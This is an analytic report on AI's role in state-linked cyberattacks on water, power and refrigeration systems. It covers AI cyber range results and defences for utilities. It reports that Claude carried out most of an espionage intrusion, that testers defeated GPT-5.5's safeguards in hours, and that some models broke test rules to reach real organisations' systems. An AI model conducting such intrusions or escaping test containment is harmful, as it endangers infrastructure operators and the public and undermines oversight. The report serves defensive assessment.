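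OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) describes banned ChatGPT accounts that appeared to belong to the group. OpenAI based the link on an assessment from a source it called credible but did not name. The users asked for default passwords for industrial equipment and lists of electricity companies and common controllers in Jordan. They also asked for help with faulty scripts, advice on disguising malicious code, and ways to obtain passwords after a break-in.

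OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT had given the group only "limited, incremental capabilities" that it could have got from other tools. The Record asked how the company had determined this and got no reply. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its product did little harm. Still, the requests it published support the conclusion, since manufacturers print default passwords in manuals that anyone can find with a search engine. The conclusion applies to what the group asked of 2024's models, which were much weaker than today's.

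A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) again reported no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. Requiring new capabilities is a strict test, because an attacker who does familiar things ten times faster has also gained a great deal.

By 2026 the group had moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls at organisations in the United States and Britain, according to Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), which is based on work with Siemens. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the group had spent 18 months building up and rotating more than 65 rented servers, which carried commercial engineering software. The group needed no custom malware. Patience, practice and ordinary software can therefore explain its progress,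 although a model could have helped its members learn to use that software.

Recorded Future, which tracks the group as GreenJuliett, reported the first evidence that it had made AI part of its own systems in November 2026. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) summarises the findings. In October, researchers found settings for LiteLLM, a free program that connects users to several AI models through one interface, along with chat applications for Persian speakers. They also saw servers in the group's anonymising network communicating with servers that host Claude.

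These findings suggest that the group now uses AI as a shared tool, whereas in 2024 its members used individual ChatGPT accounts. But Recorded Future said only that the operators "likely" used the systems where it found LiteLLM, and it did not confirm any specific misuse of Claude. Operators could use a gateway like LiteLLM to write attack scripts, translate emails or both.

*Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) covered the same research on 2 December and included an interview with one of the analysts, who said that some of the group's servers were "primed for use" the week before. The analyst had seen no new targeting from them. Both articles depend on Recorded Future, so they count as one source on the AI systems.

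### The water and refrigeration attacks

| Attack | Reported effect | Who did it | Evidence that AI was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli food plant, May 2026 | Damaged freezers; production stopped for over a week | Iranian military hackers, according to the firm that investigated | No direct evidence; the investigator suspects it |
| US water systems, summer 2026 | Boil-water notices and manual operation in some places | Suspected Iranian hackers | None published |
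| British power plant, summer 2026 | A four-day shutdown, according to the *Telegraph* | Iran-backed hackers, according to the *Telegraph* | None published |
| French refrigeration, October 2026 | About 700 shops affected; at least 15 fires | An IRGC unit, according to France | Not determined |
| European refrigeration, November 2026 | Businesses in at least 11 countries affected | Disputed | Not determined |

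It is well established that American water systems were attacked, but the published figures measure different things. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports attacks on more than 30 systems in Minnesota in late July. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) counts states, while TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* gives a national total of systems for one month. That total presumably includes the Minnesota systems, so adding the two figures would count them twice. A system can also be targeted without being disrupted. In early August, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) found no widespread disruption to supply or treatment, although intruders affected water pressure in some towns.

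Iran is strongly suspected of these attacks. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) calls them Iranian without qualification, while the officials quoted by CBS said only that Iran-backed hackers might be involved. Mueller had medium confidence that the same actor was behind the American attacks and the one on the British power plant. He also noted that nobody had said what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers had reached.

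*France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) reports that French authorities formally attributed the French attacks to Shahid Kaveh, an IRGC cyber unit. They cited traces of Farsi text, and tools and servers that the attackers had used to study other industrial equipment. The same hackers caused moderate disruption at several small hydroelectric plants. American agencies say that Shahid Kaveh is another name for CyberAv3ngers.

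The French report does not cover the second wave, in early November, which hit British meat suppliers and three sites of France's blood service. Okunytė (2026), in *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems*, reports that pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility a few days before France blamed Iran. Hackers often have reasons to claim attacks they didn't carry out, so the claim is weak evidence unless the groups can show something only the attackers would know. Recorded Future's researchers think CyberAv3ngers or an affiliate was probably behind both waves.

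These findings do not establish that Iran used AI to sabotage French freezers. CyberAv3ngers probably has a system for using AI models, American agencies equate CyberAv3ngers with Shahid Kaveh, and France blames Shahid Kaveh for the sabotage. But Recorded Future has not independently linked the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks or determined whether AI played any part in them. Even if every link between the names is correct, the unit may not have used AI in these attacks.

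The evidence that attackers used AI is slightly stronger for the Israeli food plant. Omri Segev Moyal, whose firm Profero investigated the attack, told NPR that AI appeared to help Iranian hackers understand refrigeration equipment quickly. NPR's *A new cold war* (2026) reports that printers produced threats, malicious code turned up on office computers, and an engineer smelled smoke from the freezers. Moyal blames a group that calls itself Cyber Isnaad Front. AI help could explain the attackers' grasp of refrigeration, but so could a refrigeration engineer on their team. Recorded Future found no direct evidence of AI use.

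### The Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected that September. It said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic did not report any attempt to control industrial equipment, even at the chemical companies. Discussions of AI and infrastructure often cite the campaign nonetheless. For example, *Iran has the intent—and increasingly the tools—for AI-powered cyberattacks* (Goldman, 2026) mentions it while considering whether Iran could use AI against critical infrastructure.

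Claude did most of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it. The people may still have contributed a great deal, because a few good decisions about targets could matter more than thousands of automated commands.

Claude also made mistakes. Its results sometimes included passwords that did not work, or public information presented as secret, so the operators had to check them. Such errors mostly waste time in espionage, but in an attack on a control system, a mistake about what a setting does could trip an alarm and expose the intruder, or cause damage that the attacking state did not intend.

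Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing few technical details. The report did not list the addresses and files that defenders normally use to look for the same intruder on their own networks, so outsiders could not check the account. Some critics also doubted that the attackers had gained much, because the tools were common and most break-ins failed.

The campaign is still relevant to infrastructure because many industrial attacks start in an office network. Together with the Monterrey case, it shows that a model can do much of the work at that stage, but neither case shows what happens once an intruder reaches the controllers.

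### War as a rival explanation

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the largest attacks on water and refrigeration came later that year. Sean Tufts, a technology executive at Claroty, told Sabin that geopolitics had contributed more to the increase in industrial hacking than AI had. He thinks Iran has stopped holding back. An analyst at Recorded Future told Cybersecurity Dive that AI had "compressed the distance between intent and action" for Iran without making it a fundamentally different cyber power.

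The earlier attacks in Pennsylvania and Ireland support the war explanation, because they show that the group could already disrupt water systems with default passwords. The war gave Iran a much stronger motive to attack again. Easy targets were also plentiful. Okunytė reports that 13,000 European refrigeration systems were still vulnerable after the attacks.

But the war does not fully explain the attacks. CyberAv3ngers leased some of its servers well over a year before the fighting began, so it was preparing before the war gave it a new reason to attack. France says that Iranian operations against French interests go back at least six years. By mid-July Recorded Future was describing the fighting as a low-level conflict, yet the refrigeration attacks in Europe came months after that. Attacks therefore did not simply rise and fall with the fighting, though the war could still have led to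 the later ones, since a government may turn to hacking when it is firing fewer missiles.

War and AI can also strengthen each other's effects. Suppose, using invented figures, that a group makes 10 serious attempts a year in peacetime without AI. War alone would raise this to 40, AI alone to 20, and both together to 80. Of the 70 extra attempts, 30 would have happened with war alone, 10 with AI alone, and the other 30 only with both. Removing the war would therefore prevent 60 of the 80 attempts, and removing AI would prevent 40. These figures overlap because each includes the 30 attempts that require both war and AI, so asking what would happen without one of them is more useful than arguing over which was the "real" cause.

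Governments can look for evidence of AI's role by studying attackers who have the same models but are not at war. If AI is the main cause, criminals and other states should also be attacking exposed controllers much more often. Nozomi has seen more probing of industrial equipment, but Mueller says it is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. Analysts could also watch whether Iranian attacks drop sharply during a lasting ceasefire while models keep improving. If they do, motive probably matters more than AI.

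### A test for "AI-enabled" claims

Officials, companies and journalists use "AI-enabled" to describe anything from a hacker asking a chatbot for a password once to an AI agent running most of an intrusion. Three questions help clarify what the term means in a given case.

The best evidence that an attacker used AI is a record of the conversations with the model, or the attacker's own files. AI software on a server is weaker evidence, because it shows only what the attacker could have used. The style of the code is weaker still. Recorded Future cites the security firm Group-IB, which found emojis in the error messages of an Iranian spying program and took them as a sign that a model had written part of the code. The speed or skill of an attack is the weakest evidence, because skilled teams attacked industrial equipment long before language models existed. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) expects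 AI tools to close the gap between ordinary attackers and such teams soon, which implies that the tools had not yet done so.

Counts of attack tools require particular care to interpret. On 19 November 2026, Recorded Future found 2,978 servers running ARTEX, a freely available AI agent that breaks into systems largely on its own. That was nearly twice as many as four weeks earlier. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks took place or how many of the targets were industrial, and some of the servers may belong to security testers.

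How much AI mattered in an attack depends partly on which stage it affected. Help with finding targets matters little if the attacker already had a long list of them, but help with understanding how a plant works could matter much more, because that knowledge has been scarce.

To judge whether an attack would have worked without AI, an assessor can start by looking for a similar attack from before the group had a useful model, then consider the group's skill and how much time it had. A large number of victims doesn't necessarily mean the group needed AI, because an ordinary script can repeat one command to change the same setting in 700 shops.

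| Case | Evidence of AI use | Stage affected | Without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberAv3ngers on ChatGPT, 2024 | Strong: the provider's records | Finding targets and preparing tools | The group could probably have got the same help elsewhere |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Strong, but only Anthropic has the full records | Most of an office-network intrusion | Possible, but slower or with more people |
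| Monterrey water utility, 2026 | Strong: the attacker's own files | Finding the industrial link and building tools | The attempt on the industrial side failed even with AI |
| Siemens controllers, 2026 | An official finding, with no published basis | Preparing tools | Probably possible, but slower and with more skill |
| US water systems, 2026 | None published | Unknown | Probably, since similar attacks worked in 2023 |
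| French refrigeration, 2026 | None for the attack itself | Unknown | Unknown |

The answer to the last question is often "yes, but later" or "yes, but in fewer places". Either difference can be important. A utility that would have had a month to replace an exposed controller may now have a day, and a small team may be able to attack more towns at once. An assessment should therefore state the time saved or the targets added, with a range if the figure is uncertain. If investigators have found only a chatbot account or an AI program on a server, the assessment should state only that the attackers had access to AI.

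## Testing what models can do against industrial systems

Tests can show what a model can do before an attacker tries it, and the newest results go well beyond what investigators have found in real attacks. In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that AI models had moved physical equipment in an isolated industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, navigated unfamiliar systems and changed their approach when blocked. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a break-in at the edge of the network to the industrial control network.

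*Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) gives 16 minutes as the time taken to breach the network and manipulate the equipment together. Anyone who quotes the figure should check at what point the timing ended. Booz Allen also sells cyber defence, so it benefits from a striking result.

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a better-documented test. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network without human help. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional research firm, not an energy company or an industrial system as the name might suggest. It has separate zones for corporate, management and research computers, a special workstation for administrators and automated protection software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre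 (NCSC) helped review the design, and nobody planted a way in. The models' only instruction was to take control of the research computers.

GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours may refer to the fastest run, since *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, but needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

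AISI attached many caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards, no staff were watching the network, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings probably matters most, because it let the models reach protected services directly, when the designers had intended them to break into the outer machines first.

Even so, the result matters for infrastructure because many industrial attacks begin in an office network. A few months earlier, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) wrote in *Sovereign by necessity?* that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". Zero Energy is good evidence that the best models can now create such access, at least when nobody is there to stop them. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), NCSC tells all organisations that their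 risks have changed.

### How a cyber range works

To test a model on a cyber range, testers put it on one of the simulated computers, give it a goal and let it work as an agent until it succeeds or reaches a limit, usually a set number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). They then reset the range and repeat the test, because results vary from run to run. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives ten as the standard number of attempts at each task.

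When the designers of a test have planned a route through the network, they can divide the attack into steps, which are milestones that testers can recognise, such as obtaining a password or taking over another machine. Testers can then score a run by how many steps the model completed, and a set of runs by the average number of steps completed or the share of runs that reached the end.

The steps in an attack vary in difficulty. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its two earlier ranges, reports a best run of 22 out of 32 steps (69%) on a corporate network. The researchers estimated that those 22 steps would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. By that estimate, the last ten steps made up more than half the work. The human estimate is uncertain, since Woodward and Rogoyski give some 20 hours for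 a 32-step corporate network that AISI used in July.

Zero Energy has no planned route, so there is no obvious list of steps to count. The measures that matter are whether the model reached the goal, how long it took and how much it cost. The lack of a set route makes the test more like a real attack, but it is harder to tell how near the model came when it fails.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies have sometimes broken the rules of a test and reached real organisations' systems. Testers therefore need to contain every run and check how the model got its result.

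### AISI's industrial range

AISI calls its 32-step corporate range "The Last Ones" and its seven-step industrial range "Cooling Tower". The results below come from AISI's paper, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Woodward and Rogoyski's account of a later assessment.

| Model | Corporate range, 32 steps | Industrial range, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens | Not given |
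| Newest models in February 2026 | Average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens (Claude Opus 4.6) | Average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and never more than 3 |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Finished 3 of 10 runs | Did not finish |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Finished 6 of 10 runs | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Finished 1 of 10 runs; average of 17 steps | Not given |

Within about three months, the best result on the industrial range went from three steps to a complete attack. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed to finish the range, and AISI got the three successes from a later version of the same model. A government that tests a model only once, before release, can therefore miss a large improvement.

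The low early scores provide little evidence about whether models could handle industrial equipment. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview both got stuck on the ordinary computing steps that come before the control system, so they never reached the equipment. The attacker at the Monterrey water utility also failed before reaching the industrial side. In both cases, a model that was only better at office networks might have gone much further.

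Both ranges also simulate small, undefended networks where the attacker starts with a foothold inside. AISI's three successes therefore show what Mythos Preview could do after somebody had got in, but they don't measure how hard getting in would be.

### More computing for each attempt

A model allowed more tokens can try more approaches and recover from more errors. In AISI's paper, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular skill for this. The researchers found no point at which extra tokens stopped helping.

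They describe the relationship as log-linear, meaning each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of steps. If the largest gain applied to a model that averages 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, it would average about 15.6 with 100 million. Going from 10 million to 20 million tokens would add about 1.7 steps, and so would going from 50 million to 100 million, which takes five times as many extra tokens.

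Progress by this route starts out very cheap but gets steadily more expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an NCSC estimate from March 2026 that a full attempt on a simulated corporate network cost about £65. At $168 a run, a state could attack Zero Energy a thousand times for $168,000, less than the yearly cost of a small team of professional hackers. Testers choose the budget for a published test, and a hostile state could afford to exceed it. AISI expects recent models would do even better with more than 100 million tokens.

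Getting the same result also costs less with newer models. Each success on Zero Energy cost about 60% less with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra. An assessor who assumes that only rich states can afford the strongest attacks would have to revise that assumption with almost every release.

### What three successes in ten supports

Three successes in ten runs do not show that a model succeeds 30% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 20% or 50% could easily produce the same result. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit reasonably well with what the testers saw. For small numbers of runs, the Wilson method is a good choice:

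(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the formula becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, which gives an interval from 11% to 60%. A more cautious method, called "exact", gives 7% to 65%.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, corporate range: 1 of 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
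| Mythos Preview, industrial range: 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, corporate range: 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |

So Mythos Preview's true success rate on the industrial range could be anywhere from one in ten to more than half. The data also don't establish that the industrial range was harder for it than the corporate one. If the two were equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap as large as three successes against six more than a third of the time. The Zero Energy result is much firmer, but a model that fails one time in five could still succeed twelve times out of twelve.

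The width of the interval matters when an attacker can try again. If the true rate is 11%, five independent attempts give a 44% chance of at least one success. If it is 60%, the chance is 99%. Running the test about 80 times would narrow the interval around a result near 30% to roughly ten points either way. Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's price on Zero Energy, that would cost only about $13,000, which a government should be willing to pay before it bases a large programme on the result.

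The 11% to 60% interval covers only chance variation between runs of one model on one range with the same settings. It does not account for differences between the range and a real plant, so it is not an estimate of Mythos Preview's chance of sabotaging a power station.

### Kimi K3 and what any state can download

An open-weight model is the more relevant test subject for a state that fears losing access to American models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July. According to AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trails the leading American closed models.

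According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the top American models got through an average of 28.5 steps on the corporate range, while Kimi K3 managed 17. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. Its average includes the finished run, so the other nine must have stopped at about step 15 on average. A gap of one success against six could arise by chance about 6% of the time, but the large difference in steps makes it much more likely that Kimi K3 is weaker.

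Kimi K3 was further behind the most capable closed models at exploiting software flaws. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser, it scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model's 24%. But its score came entirely from partial successes. It never gained full control of the program, whereas the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

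Lacking that ability would hinder a state trying to break into a well-maintained network. It would matter much less against a water utility with a default password, the weakness CyberAv3ngers used to get into American systems in 2023. Woodward and Rogoyski give no result for Kimi K3 on the industrial range, so its ability there is an open question.

The practical gap may be smaller than the scores suggest, because the testers ran the American models without the safeguards that ordinary users face, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A determined state might get past the safeguards on a hosted model too. AISI's testers found a method in six hours that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against all the malicious cyber requests they tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards.

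Open-weight models also appear to catch up with closed ones quickly. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview, a closed model, was the first to finish the corporate range, and the open-weight Kimi K3 finished it in July. Three months is a shaky estimate of the gap, because it depends on a single successful run, and Kimi K3 had not matched the closed models' reliability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the general gap at four to eight months. A government that learns of a dangerous ability in a closed model should probably plan on having months, not years, before any state can download a model with a similar one.

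### Tests by companies that sell protection

The industrial security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks, not on carrying them out. It gave each model information about possible targets and asked for the steps to achieve a particular objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the study included 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three of the ten models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, the strongest foreign one scored 36.2% and the strongest American one 5.2%.

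If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made about 252, so chance affects these results much less than it affects AISI's ten runs. The 95% interval for a rate of 36.2% would be about 30% to 42% if the attempts were independent. It would be wider if they covered only a few similar targets.

The bigger problem is that Frenos named none of the models, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test or find out whether a hostile state could get the high scorers. Sabin also doesn't report how Frenos treated refusals. If it counted them as failures, a frontier model that plans well could have scored low because of its safeguards.

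The difference between 36% and 90% may also matter less than it appears. If attempts are independent, a state that asks the open-weight model for five plans has an 89% chance of getting at least one good one, but it then has to recognise which one is good. An experienced engineer might be able to do that on paper, and would then find the weaker model nearly as useful as the stronger one. An amateur would have to try the plans on a real plant, where each failure could reveal the attack.

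Claroty's claim that AI repeated six months of its research on industrial devices in 28 minutes is harder to interpret. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so the AI would be more than 2,000 times as fast. But the original researchers had to find out what was worth looking for, which people repeating their own work already know. If Claroty had published its findings before the developer trained the model, the training data might also have included some of the answer. A fair test would give a device that nobody has studied to two similar teams, only one of which has the model.

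*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report that Claude could help hackers develop ways to attack the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) used by water utilities. That testing may be Claroty's, so an assessor should find out who did it before counting it as separate evidence.

Frenos and Claroty both sell defences against the attacks they describe. Their results are more believable because they point in the same direction as those of AISI, which has no product to sell. But the companies' figures should not go into a risk estimate until outsiders can examine the tasks and scoring.

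### From a range to a real plant

A range usually has no active defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection, but nobody investigated alarms, disconnected machines or changed passwords during the attack. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) quotes Simon Vernon of the SANS Institute, a security training company, as saying that ranges can often feel "static". How much a human response would help depends on how fast the attack moves and how easy it is to detect. A night shift has time to notice an attack that takes 15 hours, but one that reaches the control network in 16 minutes may be over before anyone reads the first alert.

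NCSC said in March 2026 that attacks by the models available then tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In October, Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that agents can already survey a network without necessarily setting off alarms. Newer models may be harder to detect, but neither statement includes a measurement. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which should make it possible to measure how easily attacks are detected.

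Many plants also have safety systems, separate equipment that shuts down a process when a pressure or temperature passes its limit. A model that takes over a controller in a simulation has not necessarily defeated this equipment, so its commands might achieve nothing at a real plant, where staff can also close a valve by hand. An assessor reading a range result should check whether the test ended with a command sent to a controller or with a dangerous physical condition.

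Models are also less familiar with real equipment than simulations suggest. Plants contain decades-old devices and undocumented local changes, and few of their manuals and programs are likely to be in a model's training data. NCSC found in March that models performed much worse on kinds of work with little training data. Booz Allen's models apparently coped with unfamiliar systems, so this obstacle may be weakening, but eight scenarios in one laboratory can't represent thousands of different plants.

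Mistakes on a range do no lasting harm, because the testers can reset it. At a real plant, as Sabin notes, even a failed attack might disrupt the service. A state that wants a hidden foothold for a future war would lose it if the model set off an alarm, but a state that wants any disruption it can get might be satisfied with a failed attack. A range that records only completed attacks would therefore understate the danger from states that seek any disruption.

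Real networks are in some ways easier to attack than ranges. Zero Energy, for example, had no forgotten old computers and no employees to trick. AISI also used no human operator to steer the models, and it acknowledges that better connecting software or a larger budget could have improved their results. Range scores therefore do not always overstate what models could do against real networks.

### From a score to a statement about a state

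A success on a range is stronger evidence than a failure. One completed attack shows that a model can carry it out under those conditions, but a model that has failed ten times might still succeed with a larger budget, better software or next month's update. Tests can therefore set a lower bound on what a state could do, but seldom an upper bound.

A bounded statement about what a model can do gives the task, the conditions, the interval, the date and the state's access to the model. The table gives corrected versions of three claims that go beyond the evidence.

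| Loose claim | Bounded statement |
|---|---|
| "AI can shut down power stations." | In May 2026 one closed model, starting from a foothold, completed an attack on a small, undefended industrial simulation in 3 of 10 runs (interval 11% to 60%). |
| "China's Kimi K3 can hack the grid." | In July 2026 an open-weight model completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in 1 of 10 runs (interval 2% to 40%). This says nothing direct about industrial systems. |
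| "GPT-5.5 failed the industrial test, so utilities are safe from it." | GPT-5.5 did not finish the industrial range with the software and budget that AISI used. It got stuck before the control system. |

To estimate the risk of a real attack from such a statement, the assessor has to add the stages that the range test didn't include. Suppose, using invented figures, that a state has a 10% chance of getting a foothold in a given utility, that defenders miss the intrusion half the time, and that safety equipment and staff fail to prevent the damage one time in five. The chance of all three is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 1%. Multiplying this by the range result of 11% to 60% gives a chance of damage of about 0.1% to 0.6% for each utility attacked. If the state attacked 100 utilities, the expected number of successes would be about 0.1 to 0.6.

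On these figures, the model's range score is a hundred times the chance of real damage, and the three invented numbers affect that estimate as much as the tested one. A government could learn more by measuring how often its utilities notice intruders than by running the model ten more times.

The calculation also leaves out uplift, meaning how much AI would help a human attacker. Skilled people might have completed the same seven steps without AI, and AISI did not measure uplift for the models on Zero Energy.

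Any such statement should also say how long it is valid. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. At the February rate, the length would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. An assessor with only a six-month-old score should treat it as a minimum for what the newest models can do, and ask for a new test before assuming that models still can't do a task they failed.

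## Choosing defences from the findings

An assessor can rank defences by how much loss each would prevent for its cost. The assessor also has to allow for the attacker's reaction, since a hostile state can change targets or models. A defence that works whichever model the attacker uses should rank higher, because no government can control who downloads an open-weight model.

### Three defences for water utilities

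In the invented example of attacks on water utilities, language models raised the expected loss to $6 million a year (40 attempts, a 3% success rate and a cost of $5 million per success). A government could respond by taking three quarters of the exposed controllers off the internet. It could also get AI companies to shut out the hostile state's hackers (a provider ban), which is assumed to return attempts to 20 a year, or help utilities practise running their plants by hand, which is assumed to halve the cost of a successful attack.

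| Defence | Loss if attackers don't adapt | Loss if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect three quarters of exposed controllers | 10 × 0.03 × $5 million = $1.5 million | $6 million, if every attempt moves to the remaining controllers |
| Provider ban | 20 × 0.03 × $5 million = $3 million | $6 million, if all switch to an equally useful open-weight model |
| Practise manual operation | 40 × 0.03 × $2.5 million = $3 million | More than $3 million, if they learn to break equipment |

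Disconnection prevents the most loss if the attackers don't react, because 30 of the 40 attempts lose their target. If more than 10 of those 30 move to the remaining controllers, the loss rises above $3 million and the ban prevents more, provided nobody evades it.

Recent attacks suggest that many attempts would move to other targets. Iranian-affiliated hackers compromised at least 75 Unitronics controllers in a campaign that began in November 2023. They were attacking Rockwell equipment by the spring of 2026 and had added Schneider and Siemens controllers by July, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. They would also still have many devices to attack. *CISA Alert* (2026), by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, counted 2,945 Rockwell devices in the United States on 30 July. Not all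 of them belong to water utilities, but removing three quarters would still leave more than 700.

Disconnection is still worthwhile, because each utility that disconnects its controllers protects itself wherever the attackers go next. The national benefit should also grow quickly once very few exposed controllers remain. Until then, the order of disconnection matters. The FBI found that the harm from July's attacks depended partly on whether a controller ran equipment or only monitored it. If the government removes the most dangerous controllers first, and each successful attack on the rest costs only $1 million, the loss falls to $1.2 million even if attackers redirect all 40 attempts to the controllers that remain.

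The provider ban works only if attackers find open-weight models much less useful. There is little public evidence of what hackers do after a ban, but they could switch to open-weight models. The best foreign open-weight model in Frenos's tests produced a complete attack plan about a third of the time. Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder told Sabin that better software could have improved the models' results.

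If all the hackers switched to an open-weight model that let them still make 40 attempts but didn't make them more skilful, the success rate would fall to 2% and the loss to $4 million. The ban would then save $2 million a year until open-weight models caught up, which has recently taken months. A ban costs the government little and is worth having, but an assessor shouldn't count on its savings for long.

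### Protecting controllers

The main protections in the August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers work regardless of how the attacker wrote the attack script. Owners first list every controller so that none is overlooked, then take the controllers off the internet so that scanning services no longer reveal them. Strong passwords stop an attacker who knows only the default password, and separate networks keep an intruder in the office email away from the pumps. To detect intruders who get past these protections, NSA and its partners recommend alerts for commands that change a controller outside maintenance hours and for connections from computers that engineers don't normally use.

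A small utility can't do everything at once. In an alert during the July attacks, CISA (2026) named three priorities: disconnecting the controllers, setting passwords, and accepting remote connections only from known computers. It did not include monitoring, which helps less when nobody is on duty to read the alerts.

The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) adds two measures that need no new software. Many controllers have a physical switch that blocks changes to their program, and staff can practise running the plant by hand. In July the attackers changed controllers' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer see or control their equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding, but being able to switch to manual operation limited the harm.

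Disconnecting a controller from the internet can be hard because it is often connected through a mobile modem at a remote pump or water tower. Forescout, a security company, found that over 70% of exposed Rockwell controllers in the United States were on mobile networks. CISA warns that staff, suppliers or contractors may have installed such modems without recording them, and that a utility's routine scans may miss them. Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Warns Water Utilities* that many of the controllers attacked in July had no firewall between the modem and the internet.

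One clean-up shows governments can fix this kind of exposure quickly. In October 2024 Censys found nearly 400 control screens for American water facilities online, all running the same software. Anyone with a browser could view 264 of them and fully control another 40. *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* explains that Censys alerted the software's maker and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) because it expected utilities to ignore a stranger's warning. Utilities had secured 24% of the open systems within nine days and 58% by mid-November. By May 2025 fewer than 20 remained open.

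The shared software probably helped, since one manufacturer could contact all the affected customers. Similar systems can also help attackers. In July 2026, the FBI noticed that several victims had similar network set-ups provided by outside contractors. A government that finds one badly configured site should therefore ask who set it up and check that contractor's other customers.

### Why small utilities lag behind

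Water utilities have known about these weaknesses for years. Route Fifty's *More than 70% of surveyed water systems failed* (2024) reports that most systems surveyed after September 2023 did not meet certain EPA security standards. More than 97% of the country's 156,000 public water systems serve fewer than 10,000 customers, and some have only one employee.

Even willing utilities can struggle to complete security training and act on it. Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* describes a pilot, sponsored by Microsoft, in which the institute offered utilities free training and coaching. Of 113 utilities that expressed interest, 72 began the course and 43 finished. It should have taken about six weeks, but most participants needed much longer. Asked what might stop them from acting on the training, participants most often cited a lack of security staff (26 responses),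 money (24) and guidance (13). These utilities had volunteered, so the rest of the sector may find it harder.

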